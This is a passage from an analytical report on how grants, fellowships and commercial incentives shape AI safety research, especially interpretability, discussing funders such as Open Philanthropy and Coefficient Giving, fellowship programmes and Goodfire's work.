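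Funding determines whether researchers can afford to study some questions. Resolution's founders had chosen theory and automation before they received the grant, and had hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Their target of 40 to 80 staff did not come from the grant either, but the money pays for hiring and for AI research time on a scale that would be hard for a small non-profit.

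The evidence that funding makes researchers switch from one question to another is weaker. The 2025 request set conditions for funding, such as comparisons with black-box methods. This is a documented influence on the design of funded projects, but it doesn't show that any particular researcher changed subject. The laboratories' similar decisions can't count as support either, because of the timing already described.

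*A genealogy of AI safety*, a broader history, covers 323 events, 129 people and organisations and 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026. It finds that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years, which suggests a loose connection. Such a long delay makes it easy to mistake a late funder for the founder of a field. But the result depends on which events the history includes and how it dates the start of a direction, and the history would not detect a quick effect of funding on one person's project.

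Resolution says that safety research inside the AI companies tends towards uniformity, and believes most of it has collapsed into too few bets, most of them purely experimental. One of its founders is a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind who knows such places well, but the founders also had a new organisation to promote. Anthropic's change of priorities is consistent with their account, but the two companies still support several kinds of interpretability research, so "collapsed" seems too strong for interpretability.

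### Effects on who enters the field

Funding for training has a more direct effect, because a fellowship pays people to spend months on research. By late 2025 the company Goodfire was also training newcomers through its own interpretability fellowship. Companies sometimes fund individual students too. Mace AI funds a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety, according to UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026).

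*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2 December 2026) counted the projects and mentors' research streams on the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg labelled each one with its research themes, including mechanistic interpretability, and treated each project as a senior researcher's bet on what the next generation should learn.

Garg's count measures how many projects were offered, not how many people work on them. A mentor's stream may take several fellows, while a listed project may attract none. The shares also depend on how projects are labelled and whether a project can have more than one label. For example, a project on using probes to monitor deception could reasonably count as interpretability, monitoring or both. Having a second person label the same projects would show how much the labelling affects the shares. Garg's figures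 also aren't comparable with the 2023 count of final projects at ARENA, which recorded students' choices on one course.

Project counts also don't show what happens afterwards. *Where do AI safety fellows go* describes a dataset of more than 600 former fellows. It leaves open how many still work in AI safety after one, two or three years, which programmes lead to which employers, and what the fellows would have done without a place. The last question is the hardest, but programmes could begin to answer it by tracking both the applicants who narrowly got a place and those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar when they apply.

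Funding can also make it harder for new researchers to get trained. *Resolution* plans to hire experienced people rather than train those who still need close supervision, and its founders worry that they may draw mentors away from younger researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost all entry programmes prepare people for research, although other careers are more neglected. Together, these sources suggest that the field offers many short introductions to research but fewer ways to continue, though they do not show that interpretability is worse off than other subjects.

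The evidence suggests only that funding creates places and that the people who choose the mentors decide which subjects those places cover. How many additional researchers this produces is still unknown.

### Effects on which results earn rewards

Open Philanthropy's 2025 conditions favored research that exposed the weaknesses of interpretability methods. A researcher who showed why a method failed at a realistic task would have met one of its stated preferences, and so had an advantage over someone who slightly improved a standard SAE score. Checking whether Open Philanthropy followed these preferences when it selected proposals would require the rejected proposals as well as the successful ones.

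Coefficient Giving now also favors ambition and speed. Most of its grants over $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had moved from interpretability to AI control. It approved $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. It says that staff time is its main limit, and that it still turns down good proposals to focus on its most important bets.

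Quick decisions about large sums probably favour people whom grantmakers already know and organisations that can hire fast. A careful replication of someone else's circuit needs neither a large team nor a famous director, and grantmakers may think it achieves too little to justify their time. This is an inference from how the process works, and Coefficient Giving has not published data comparing applicants that would test it. Its grants for research expenses may still reach small projects.

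Commercial rewards are less visible because companies choose what to release. Goodfire's price in the talks with OpenAI rose far above its February valuation, but the talks followed both security breaches and new research, so the increase cannot be attributed to any one result. No investor or customer is publicly known to have made Goodfire change or withhold a finding. Its work at OpenAI is the first arrangement that allows outsiders to look for such interference. They can compare what Goodfire's assessors publish with what OpenAI removes or delays, but only if OpenAI discloses the removals and delays.
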